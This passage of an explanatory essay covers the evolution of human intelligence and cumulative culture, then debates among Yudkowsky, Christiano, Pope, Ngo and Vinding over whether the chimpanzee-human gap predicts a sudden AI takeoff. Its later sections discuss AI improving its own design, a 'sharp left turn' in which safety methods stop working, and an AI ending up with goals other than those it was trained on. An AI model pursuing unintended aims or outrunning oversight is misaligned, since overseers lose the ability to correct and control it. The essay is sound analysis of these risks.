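| Beads and engravings in Africa | From rare or absent to well established | Roughly 100,000 years |
| World population | From a few million to eight billion | About 12,000 years |

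Brain size did not increase in step with advances in tools. There was no clear growth in the brains of the australopiths that probably made the first stone tools. Average brain volume didn't rise during the rapid growth in population, and by Tattersall's figures it has fallen about 11% since the late Ice Age. Tattersall suggests that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue, but this is speculation, and other researchers dispute how much brains have shrunk.

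### Was human intelligence improbable?

A change can be gradual once it starts and still be very unlikely to start. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human-like intelligence required one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the Sun's lifetime. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten billion years. Intelligence should have appeared much earlier if it normally evolved quickly. But if it normally takes longer than a star lasts, the few planets where it evolves in time will tend to get it late.

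The more hard steps there are, the later the last one tends to come. On planets where all *n* steps happen in time, the last one comes on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the available period. With one hard step, that is the halfway point, which is where Carter placed the arrival of humans. Newer models suggest that Earth will support complex life for only another one to two billion years, so humans came later in the period than he thought. If about one billion years are left, five steps fit well.

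Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, looked at eight published lists of such steps. All of them include the origin of life and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* or its intelligence. Steps are called improbable mainly because they seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence. Other cases may have died out without a trace, or the first species to succeed may have left no room for others. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria, over a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done so separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out, biologists might never have discovered this second case.

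Mills and colleagues propose that humans evolved late because conditions on Earth had to change first, for instance through a buildup of oxygen. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

Human intelligence may look unique partly because *Homo sapiens* outlived its relatives. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and Tattersall argues that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia. This suggests that further growth was fairly likely once *Homo* existed. But all three lineages descended from a common ancestor that was already *Homo*, so they can't show how likely apes were to give rise to *Homo*.

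## How much of the human advantage comes from culture?

As the human population rose into the billions, people's brains did not grow, but they learned more and more from one another, including how to farm, smelt metal and write. Anthropologists call this accumulated knowledge cumulative culture. It grows because each generation builds on what it learned from the last.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the psychologist Michael Tomasello think cumulative culture explains human success better than individual problem-solving ability does. Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, which moves forward without slipping back. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one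 habitat. If they are right, a small change in the brain may have only made humans better at learning from others, and the rest of the human advantage came from thousands of generations of that learning.

### Explorers and lost tools

Winter temperatures on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, average between −25 and −35°C. The Inuit who lived there sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They heated snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They had no springy wood for bows, so they made them from driftwood or antler strengthened with a web of sinew.

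Sir John Franklin's naval expedition became trapped in the ice off King William Island in 1846, with a large library and food for three years. Every man eventually died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his whole crew.

The comparison is imperfect because more than a hundred men abandoned Franklin's ships, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, while Amundsen had only six companions. But small parties failed too. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded in the Australian interior. They had seen local people make bread from the spores of a fern called nardoo, and made it themselves without the step that removes the poison. Burke and Wills weakened and died although they seemed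 to be eating enough. King survived because Aboriginal people took him in.

These cases show that intelligent adults can't reinvent in months or a few years what another people built up over centuries, but not how much intelligence the original inventors needed.

In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the group lost kayaks, bows and the three-pronged fishing spear. They remembered these things but could not make them again until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and reintroduced them. Boyd and colleagues report that the Polar Inuit took the tools up again immediately and that their population then grew, which suggests that the tools had not disappeared because they were no longer useful.

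### Toolkits on Pacific islands

Henrich has a theory of why small groups lose skills. Learners try to copy the best craftsman they know, and most fall short. A large population will probably include someone who equals or beats that craftsman by luck or talent, but a small one may not, in which case the standard drops a little each generation.

Michelle Kline and Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by comparing the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups at about the time of European contact. They counted the tools each group had and the parts in each tool, so a stick for prying off clams scored 1 and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with fewer people had simpler gear. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula (275,000 compared with 1,100) but only about seven times as many tools, and its tools were only about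 twice as complex.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported Henrich, one of them the Pacific study. Neither had accounted for larger societies having more specialists, who can learn harder crafts because each needs to learn fewer. Vaesen and colleagues also rejected Henrich's best-known example, the supposed decline of technology in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easier to make than the baskets and canoes they kept making.

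In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that their theory concerns the number of people who share information. Counting the members of one group understates that number if they also learn from their neighbours, as they did in many of the societies where the prediction failed. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping difficult skills. The distinction is reasonable, but the theory will be hard to test on past societies until researchers can measure contact between groups.

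For now, the results differ between food producers and hunter-gatherers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that among 40 groups who produced their own food, population size accounted for 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of food shortages predicts toolkits better than population density does. People lived as hunter-gatherers for almost all of human evolution, so population size is a doubtful explanation of how cumulative culture began, though culture could still have accumulated for other reasons.

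### Why slightly better copying could matter so much

Suppose one person invents a skill, and each person who has it teaches one other, who learns it with probability *p*. On average, 1 + *p* + *p*² + ... = 1/(1 − *p*) people will ever have the skill. If one in 20 of them also improves it, the average number of improvements before the skill disappears is 1/(20(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a copy succeeds | Average number of holders | Average number of improvements |
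|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 |

A learner who copies a skill correctly 99% of the time is only 10% more reliable than one who does so 90% of the time, but the skill lasts ten times as long, which gives people ten times as many chances to improve it.

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulated this process for a whole group. The group started with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it invented a skill from scratch, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Complex culture built up only when losses made up half the events or fewer, with a large jump as their share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became. The combination rate accounted for 30%, and the rate of invention from scratch made no significant difference.

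The position of this threshold follows almost directly from how the model is set up. Every event that isn't a loss adds a skill, so gains and losses cancel when losses are half of all events. At 40%, the group gains about one skill every five steps. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. But they didn't model individual acts of copying, and instead used the loss rate to represent how faithfully people copy. They note that nobody has measured that fidelity for any species. Better copying could have produced a takeoff in culture, but no measurement places chimpanzees just below the threshold and humans just above it.

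Another limit of the simple formula is that it gives each holder only one learner. With two learners each, a holder produces 2*p* new holders on average, so a skill dies out at *p* = 0.45 but can spread at *p* = 0.55, much as Fermi's chain reaction could grow once *k* passed 1. The formula also keeps *p* the same as a skill becomes more complex, although complex skills are usually harder to copy. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that when conditions vary, learners who combine watching with trial and error may preserve a skill more reliably than those who copy exactly.

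Boyd and Richerson (1996) suggest that evolution rarely produced better copying, even if it brings such large gains, because the first animal with a talent for learning complex traditions would have none to learn. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated species that already learned socially could enter cumulative culture when copying was more than about 85% accurate, but species that began with mostly solitary learners needed nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers warn that their assumptions may exaggerate this difference. Still, a barrier like this could explain why cumulative culture is rare and why it grew quickly once it started, and it could be a threshold that only has to be crossed once.

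### Culture in other animals

Many animals have traditions. Researchers have identified 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting, that are customary in some chimpanzee communities but absent in others. Until recently, though, most apparent cases of cumulative culture were open to the objection that a single animal could have invented the whole behaviour.

Two experiments published in 2024 addressed that objection. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts if they fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar water. Bees without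 a trained demonstrator never opened it, even in colonies that had 24 days to try. Five of the 15 bees paired with a demonstrator learned both steps.

So chimpanzees and even bees can learn from others skills they did not invent themselves in the time available. But humans trained the demonstrators, and the bees' trainers had to add a temporary reward after the first step. The experiments show that animals can keep a difficult skill once it exists, but not that they can build one up over generations.

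Other experiments come closer to that. When researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced of two homing pigeons with a newcomer, routes became more direct over successive pairs. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduced this with simple simulated agents, so the improvement doesn't require sophisticated communication or thought. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), baboons tried to reproduce patterns of lit squares, and each baboon's attempts became the patterns the next baboon had to copy. The patterns gradually became more regular and easier to reproduce.

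Wild apes also depend on learning from one another. In 2025 Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues used 12 years of observations of Sumatran orangutans to simulate how the young learn a diet of roughly 250 foods. Simulated orangutans that couldn't learn from others didn't develop the full diet. A human stranded in the Arctic would also lack knowledge that people normally get from others, so the explorers' failures don't by themselves show a difference between humans and apes.

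Children still learn in groups much better than other primates do. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of three- and four-year-olds, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two reached the final stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchins did. The children who did well had received more instruction and imitated more.

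Children even copy steps that visibly do nothing, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward. Chimpanzees skip these steps, so they open some puzzle boxes more efficiently. But Laland and Seed describe an argument that copying everything makes sense for a species whose tools often work in ways the user can't see.

### Accumulation without an end

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that cultural accumulation is common among animals, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Pigeons can improve a route only until it is straight. Young leafcutter ant queens take fungus from their home colony when they leave to start their own. Over millions of years this has changed the fungus genetically, but the ants still only farm fungus. Human inventions, by contrast, create new problems and materials. Wheels led to carts and better roads, and later to gears and clocks.

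Morgan and Feldman connect this to the ability to keep track of long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. To make porridge, for example, a person must find a pan and ingredients, then stir until the texture is right, while remembering the overall goal. These nested sequences resemble the mental programs that Dehaene and colleagues describe. So this account of what is special about human culture relies on an ability of individual minds.

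Nobody can watch a culture for long enough to prove that its development has no limit. Early human culture would not have looked open-ended either, since stone tools stayed fairly simple for more than a million years.

### Did intelligence have to come first?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He argues that humans evolved to use knowledge and cooperate. The defences of plants and animals, such as poison, shells and speed, change only over many generations. A person who understands cause and effect can devise a new trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Language then lets others learn the idea with little effort.

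Boyd and colleagues reply that the ease of copying isn't enough to make a population better adapted. In the models they cite, imitators spread because they avoid the effort of learning for themselves. As they become common, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may be out of date. They stop spreading when copying is no more beneficial than learning alone, and the population is then only as well adapted as it was before anyone imitated. Copying brings a lasting benefit only if it also helps people produce better information, for example by building on small improvements or choosing the most successful person to copy. This is a good argument against treating culture as merely an easy way to spread ideas, but it doesn't show that people needed little intelligence to make the improvements.

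A thought experiment supports Pinker's side. A chimpanzee that could communicate perfectly with a human teacher would probably still not learn algebra, because algebra requires holding several quantities in mind and understanding how they relate. No one can run this experiment, but the bonobo raised with a symbol keyboard had teachers and a rich human culture around it, and still had trouble with a request for two things. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives roughly 40% odds that other species lack advanced cultural skills mainly because such skills aren't very useful without better general and social abilities.

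Faithful copying may depend on intelligence, since a learner with more memory and better attention makes fewer mistakes. But two-year-olds did far better than apes on the social tasks in the Herrmann test battery and only as well on the physical ones, which we would expect if social learning evolved separately from general intelligence.

### Evidence that could divide the credit

The two accounts differ over how well people understand the technology they use. If reasoning drives progress, improvements should usually come from someone who knows why they work, whereas selective copying could improve a design without that knowledge. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having chains of people adjust four weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels got faster over five "generations", but people at the end of the chains understood the physics no better than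 those at the start. This shows that technology can improve without understanding growing. But the task was small and gave quick feedback, and people who can try several settings and remember the best already have useful abilities.

Real technology seems to involve both reasoning and copying. Hadza men in Tanzania, who make their own bows, understand some of the mechanics but not all. In 1824 the Greenland hunter Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak steady while he fired a gun, so he attached a wooden plate at the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. It worked badly. The best solution came by accident, when younger hunters copied him and hid their plates below the waterline because they were embarrassed by how crude they looked.

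In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) attribute much of that culture to social organisation. Hunter-gatherers live and cooperate with many people who aren't relatives, and they often move between camps, which brings together ideas from different groups. Something similar may happen on a smaller scale in chimpanzees. A 2024 study in *Science* by Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues found that chimpanzee populations linked by past migration were more likely to share their most complex tool-using behaviours. If social organisation matters this much, a change in how hominins lived could have increased what they achieved before individual minds improved much.

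The order of events should help to decide between these explanations. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich argues that the need to acquire and store cultural knowledge drove the human brain to triple in size over the last two million years. But stone tools clearly too complex for untrained individuals to invent appear only after brains had grown to more than twice the size of an australopith's. That favours Pinker, although the record leaves out most of what people may have learned from each other, such as how to track animals, use plants and work wood. If a hominin with a brain no larger than a chimpanzee's were found with a tool that took many generations to develop, that would be strong evidence for Henrich. *Homo floresiensis* is the nearest known case, but its stone tools were fairly simple, and it may have inherited the skill from ancestors with larger brains.

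## Does the gap between humans and chimpanzees predict a jump in AI?

Even if culture did most of the work, some change in hominin brains must have made that culture possible. Yudkowsky uses the history of those brains to estimate how hard it is to improve a mind, either by enlarging it or by improving its algorithms, the step-by-step methods by which a brain or a program processes information. His argument comes down to five premises:

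1. Human ancestors became far more intelligent while their brains grew only about fourfold.
2. As brains became more efficient, extra brain tissue became more valuable.
3. Later improvements did not take evolution much longer than earlier ones.
4. Engineers will not find such improvements harder than evolution did.
5. An AI can use what it gains to improve its own design, which no animal has been able to do.

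If all five are true, an AI that reached human ability might quickly go far beyond it. Yudkowsky calls the opposite possibility an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that does *w* units of work on improving itself gains only log(*w*) units. A million units of work would then add about 14 units, and adding those 14 to the million would leave the next gain almost unchanged.

### What a fourfold increase rules out

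Brain size increased about fourfold from *Australopithecus* to humans by Yudkowsky's figure, and nearer threefold by the skull volumes that Tattersall compiled. If equal gains in ability always needed many times more hardware, as some people think, the increase should have been something like a hundredfold. Yudkowsky admits that rejecting that view may not sound like much of a conclusion. Size and algorithms changed together, so the fossils don't show what a brain of twice the size would do with the same algorithms.

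It is also unclear why human brains stopped getting larger. Larger heads make childbirth harder, which could have prevented further growth even if much larger brains would have been superintelligent. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, so Yudkowsky doubts that childbirth set a strict limit on brain size.

AI developers have needed much larger increases in hardware than hominin evolution did. The AI researcher Quintin Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that each new leading model takes a multiple of the compute of the one before. Hominin evolution shows that large gains in intelligence are possible without exponential growth in hardware, but it does not show that current AI methods can achieve such gains without that growth.

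### Why brains grew as they became more efficient

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal in total, which is now called the Jevons paradox. Yudkowsky explains it with lighting. If lamps become more efficient, light gets cheaper, and people may buy so much more of it that they spend more than before. But someone whose rooms are already bright enough will save the money.

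Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that better algorithms had made each additional bit of brain tissue more valuable, and that extra thinking was still worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had little value, natural selection should have favoured a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses such as the immune system.

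Brains could have grown even if each extra unit of thinking brought less benefit than the last. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the total amount of thinking, while the drawbacks grow in proportion to brain size. Doubling the brain's efficiency then doubles its best size, although twice as much thinking brings only 41% more benefit. If the benefit grew with the logarithm instead, the best size would stay the same. So growing brains are evidence against returns that fall off very steeply, which is all that Yudkowsky claims.

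Brains could also have grown for reasons unrelated to better algorithms. Richer food would have made a large brain easier to feed, and life in larger groups would have made thinking more useful. The fossils don't show which of these causes drove the growth, so they support the second premise only weakly.

### Did later improvements take longer?

Yudkowsky puts roughly 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He acknowledges the objection that the two steps may not have been equally large, but answers that brain size, tools and signs of speech seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace. That is reasonable for brain size, but nobody has a scale for comparing the two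 gains in intelligence.

He also points out that no other species rivals humans in intelligence. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world by being far more poisonous than the rest. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader, yet only one has language and advanced technology. However, this comparison counts only living species, which leaves out Neanderthals, who were close rivals until about 40,000 years ago.

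Yudkowsky's main caveat is that selection may have acted far more strongly on brains once hominins competed mostly by thinking. He considers the possibility that selection became a thousand times stronger over the last 1.8 million years. He accepts that this could explain why progress seemed to speed up, even if each unit of selection achieved no more than before.

Yudkowsky still doubts that returns fell sharply. A mutation with a small reproductive advantage usually disappears by chance, so if each new improvement had brought only a tiny advantage, evolution would have almost stopped. But as he also grants, this argument sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage, not for the gain in intelligence. If people competed to marry whoever seemed cleverest, for example, a very small mental improvement could have brought many more children. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker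 form. The record shows no obvious slowdown, but improvement may still have become harder.

### From evolution to engineering

Natural selection works slowly. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene giving a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Selection also can't plan ahead, so it almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, which is useless half-finished, but engineers can imagine the whole wheel before they build it. Yudkowsky concludes that whatever evolution produced should be no harder for people to produce, although evolution had a long head start.

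He then imagines that engineers need eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match modern humans, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce us. He also compares human intelligence to a thin layer of icing on a cake, because chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain structures.

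The comparison fits AI only if developers first build the abilities that humans share with chimpanzees. But they have built systems that prove theorems and write software without first building anything much like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky allows for this, since chess programs had already beaten people by methods that didn't carry over to other tasks. The order in which abilities appeared in hominins is therefore a poor guide to the order in AI, even if engineers are better designers than evolution.

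Yudkowsky's other caveat is that people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Such planets may be extremely rare, as Carter's argument about hard steps suggests. Yudkowsky compares evolution to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes ten or a hundred hours. The few who succeed tend to spend about as long on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. A hard step in evolution should likewise take a large share of Earth's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short for that, so he thinks any such step came earlier, most likely before animals as intelligent as mice.

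This is a good answer to the worry that the last stage was a lucky accident, but it doesn't help with the fifth premise. Hominins could not redesign their own brains, so their history contains no example of what happens when a mind redesigns itself.

### If size made the difference

A simpler version of the argument is based only on brain size. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a very similar structure. If the extra tissue explains the difference in intelligence, then a chimpanzee-level AI might need only a few times more compute to reach human level, and a company could buy that much within months.

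Yudkowsky rejects this version, although people often attribute it to him. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up australopith brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster. He thinks most of the difference lies in algorithms, so he considered it pointless to forecast AI from the growth of computing power alone.

Training compute also depends on more than a model's size. For a language model, it is roughly proportional to the size multiplied by the amount of text the model learns from, so tripling both takes nine times the compute. Developers have taken steps of that size repeatedly. If the simple version were right, human-sized jumps should already have happened more than once. According to Pope, OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. At least on those measures, progress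 was regular over a far wider range than the gap between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's.

Yudkowsky still thinks size matters in one way, because more hardware makes every improvement to the algorithms more valuable. Similarly, a company worth $1 billion would gain by paying $1 million for an innovation that improves everything by 1%, while a company worth $10 million would lose money. An AI that could not keep improving itself on a small computer might therefore be able to on a large one. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

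### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's selection-pressure argument is that chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce in forests, which requires little of what makes humans so successful. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at technology or culture, even though evolution had not favoured those changes. Christiano accepts that humans rose quickly. He agrees that if evolution had been selecting mainly for technology, the rise would suggest that tripling an AI's compute, with a little extra adjustment, could make it radically more powerful.

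The traits that selection favors can also change. Once hominins depended on tools and shared knowledge, those who were good with them had more children, so selection began to directly improve abilities that had been side effects. Christiano adds that knowledge mostly benefits groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution makes steady progress only on "the narrow metric it is optimizing", while any other trait may change abruptly.

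AI developers want useful systems from the start. If general reasoning is useful, they will put it into their systems as early as they can, while those systems are still weak in other ways. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then already be worth a lot of money, and the next system would be somewhat better.

This is why Christiano expects a slow takeoff in his sense. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and the four-year doubling in his criterion would require about 19%. In the fast scenario he rejects, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period at 30% in between. He also argues that if an AI able to take over the world is worth its training cost, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world. Someone should therefore have built that one first.

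Christiano also argues that the human example is strong evidence for jumps in intelligence only to people who already found the selection explanation implausible. Someone might start out 20% confident that intelligence by its nature improves in jumps, in which case human history was bound to contain one. If it doesn't, a change in selection might still have had a 50% chance of producing the jump. Learning about human history should then raise their confidence only to 33%. If that chance was just 5%, their confidence should rise to 83%.

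The argument is against drawing conclusions about engineering from evolution, not against the facts about brain size. It is also closer to Yudkowsky's position than it looks, since he had already accepted that stronger selection on brains could explain the apparent acceleration.

### Could developers make the same oversight?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo tested Christiano's argument by estimating the probability of two claims. He gave a 50% chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

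On the first question, he gave a 45% chance that other species lack advanced cultural skills mainly because selection didn't directly favour them. This fits Christiano's argument best. Selection might not favour language because it needs a listener as well as a speaker, speakers may lie, and listeners may not return the favour. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting among relatives, so such obstacles can sometimes be overcome. He gave another 15% chance that cultural skills are too complex for a species without human-like general and social abilities. In that case, an AI might also gain important skills rapidly once it had the abilities they depend on.

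On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers overlook things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee. Compute keeps growing, so if new ideas work better with more compute, an idea found ten years late could bring a much bigger jump than it would have if found on time.

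Ngo's best point is that developers set a goal, but the training process works out most of the details of the model. Developers may struggle to specify the abilities they want, so they may train on something easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope that other abilities follow. An AI company can then resemble evolution more than Christiano allows, because the training process doesn't select directly for the abilities the company wants.

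One reader calculated from Ngo's probabilities that Christiano has a 15% chance of being right, assuming that he is right only if the answer to both questions is yes, and that the answers are independent. Ngo replied that he didn't trust the questions to capture the whole debate, and that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that Ngo had misread the argument. As Shah understood it, evolution was not selecting for culture at all, rather than selecting for it badly. He compared this to studying physics for years and then taking up abstract algebra, a branch of mathematics. The physics helps you learn algebra quickly, so a graph of your algebra skills shows a jump. Your skills were low before because you were trying to learn something else, not because you had overlooked algebra. Shah would expect AI to improve steadily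 even if developers were no better than evolution at finding improvements, as long as they kept choosing systems for their usefulness.

Shah and Ngo also discussed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more gradually than human ancestors had. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

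Shah is right that the argument concerns what developers select for more than how clever the developers are. But there can still be thresholds when developers select for the right thing. If a breeder selected monkeys for accurate copying, the monkeys' accuracy might rise smoothly over many generations, but their culture could still take off suddenly once skills spread faster than they were lost.

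### The 2021 discussion

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky's main reply was that humans are evidence about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an ape, and the result could eventually do nuclear physics as well as make hand axes. He concluded that some modest changes to a mind must improve its abilities in many areas at once. He added that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

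Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He thought AI's impact would take about a year to double once it matched that of humans, while Yudkowsky could imagine it taking weeks or less. Yudkowsky again pointed to the threshold in Fermi's reactor. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, a slightly worse version of a self-improving AI may accomplish almost nothing.

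Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano said such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had done most of the work, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He thought such jumps would become rarer as investment in AI grew towards trillions of dollars.

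Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted almost nothing before the final jump, so no evidence could count against it in time. For Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, he suggested that revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 would give $160 million in 2025, but by the end of that year some coding assistants each had annualized revenue above $1 billion. Revenue grew much faster than in Christiano's example, but it still took several years to reach that level.

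Christiano named one case in which he would expect a sudden takeoff, where people refuse to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day change their minds.

The selection-pressure argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about possible minds, because the claim doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. But the claim gives no estimate of how close any AI system is to such a change. It is also consistent with developers having already made the change gradually, in systems that were useful at every stage.

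### A bottleneck that AI training never had

Pope attributes humans' rapid advance to a different, specific cause, which he thinks doesn't apply to AI. The "sharp left turn" in his title is a term from Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect this often point to the rise of humans as a precedent.

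Most animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on little except their genes, so nearly everything they learn dies with them. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply when people began to pass on what they learned.

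AI developers put most of their compute into one large model, rather than training billions of learners and then deleting them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but carrying over the earlier training would not help much. If each leading model takes ten times the compute of the last, all the earlier ones together took only about 11% as much as the newest. Pope concludes that AI has no untapped source of learning like the one culture opened up for humans, and that forecasts of AI should give the human example no weight.

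His numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to compare one update in a brain with one generation of selection. The explanation also doesn't account for why only hominins went on to build a civilisation. Chimpanzees pass on some of what they learn, so the bottleneck was already partly open. If hominins needed better minds to open it further, the human example is still some evidence of what better minds can do.

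AI systems in use also have a bottleneck. A copy of a model may work on a task for days and learn things that no other copy has learned. Its developers can save notes or turn the results into training data, but much of what it learned may be lost when the task ends. A good way to keep this knowledge and share it among all copies would resemble the change that Pope describes in humans, though its effect might not be as large.

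Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but he thinks a fast takeoff is still possible by two other routes. AI systems could do more and more AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the point where they contribute more than people. They could also seek out their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and thinks people could study it in advance using existing systems.

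Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly to make a point about goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people went on to invent birth control. They argue that an AI may likewise end up with aims other than those it was trained to have. Pope had already objected to this kind of comparison because each person today learned from scratch in modern surroundings, rather than training in the Stone Age and then entering the modern world. This dispute is separate from the one about speed, since an AI could acquire the wrong goals even if it improved gradually.

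### A step that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues against the idea that AI could be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a lot of it. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences and thinks nobody can repeat them. For example, physicists can predict the motions of the planets more accurately than before, but they can't go from no physics to physics a second time. He also notes that most of this leap took place after early humans already had brains with roughly the same potential as those of modern humans.

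Vinding concludes that future minds won't be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of a computer built around a star. Physicists can already work out limits on how much it could compute and how long it would take to exchange messages with another one. Vinding also concludes that a single machine is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world suddenly, because no single human brain did so.

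The first conclusion is true in a limited sense, because knowing the limits on a superior mind isn't enough to predict or control it. Someone can understand the rules of chess and the principles behind a chess program and still be unable to predict its moves or beat it.

Yudkowsky had answered the claim about unrepeatable steps in advance. He wrote that every invention happens only once, yet new ones keep coming. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed important thresholds, but very doubtful that they had crossed all of them.

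Vinding also uses chess to question the view that human intelligence varies little and AI can rise far above it. The best human rating is about 2,500 Elo points above an early beginner's, while perfect play is estimated to be only about 700 points above the best human rating. But chess has a ceiling, because even a perfect player can't do better than draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Science and technology have no known ceiling so close to human ability.

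His second conclusion is stronger, since it fits the evidence that humans owe much of their power to learning from one another. It counts against the idea of an AI improving itself in isolation. But companies run many copies of the same model at once, and those copies can exchange text and data much faster than people can talk. If networks of brains explain human success, it may be better to compare human society with a large population of AI systems.

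## How far apart are ordinary and exceptional people, and why?

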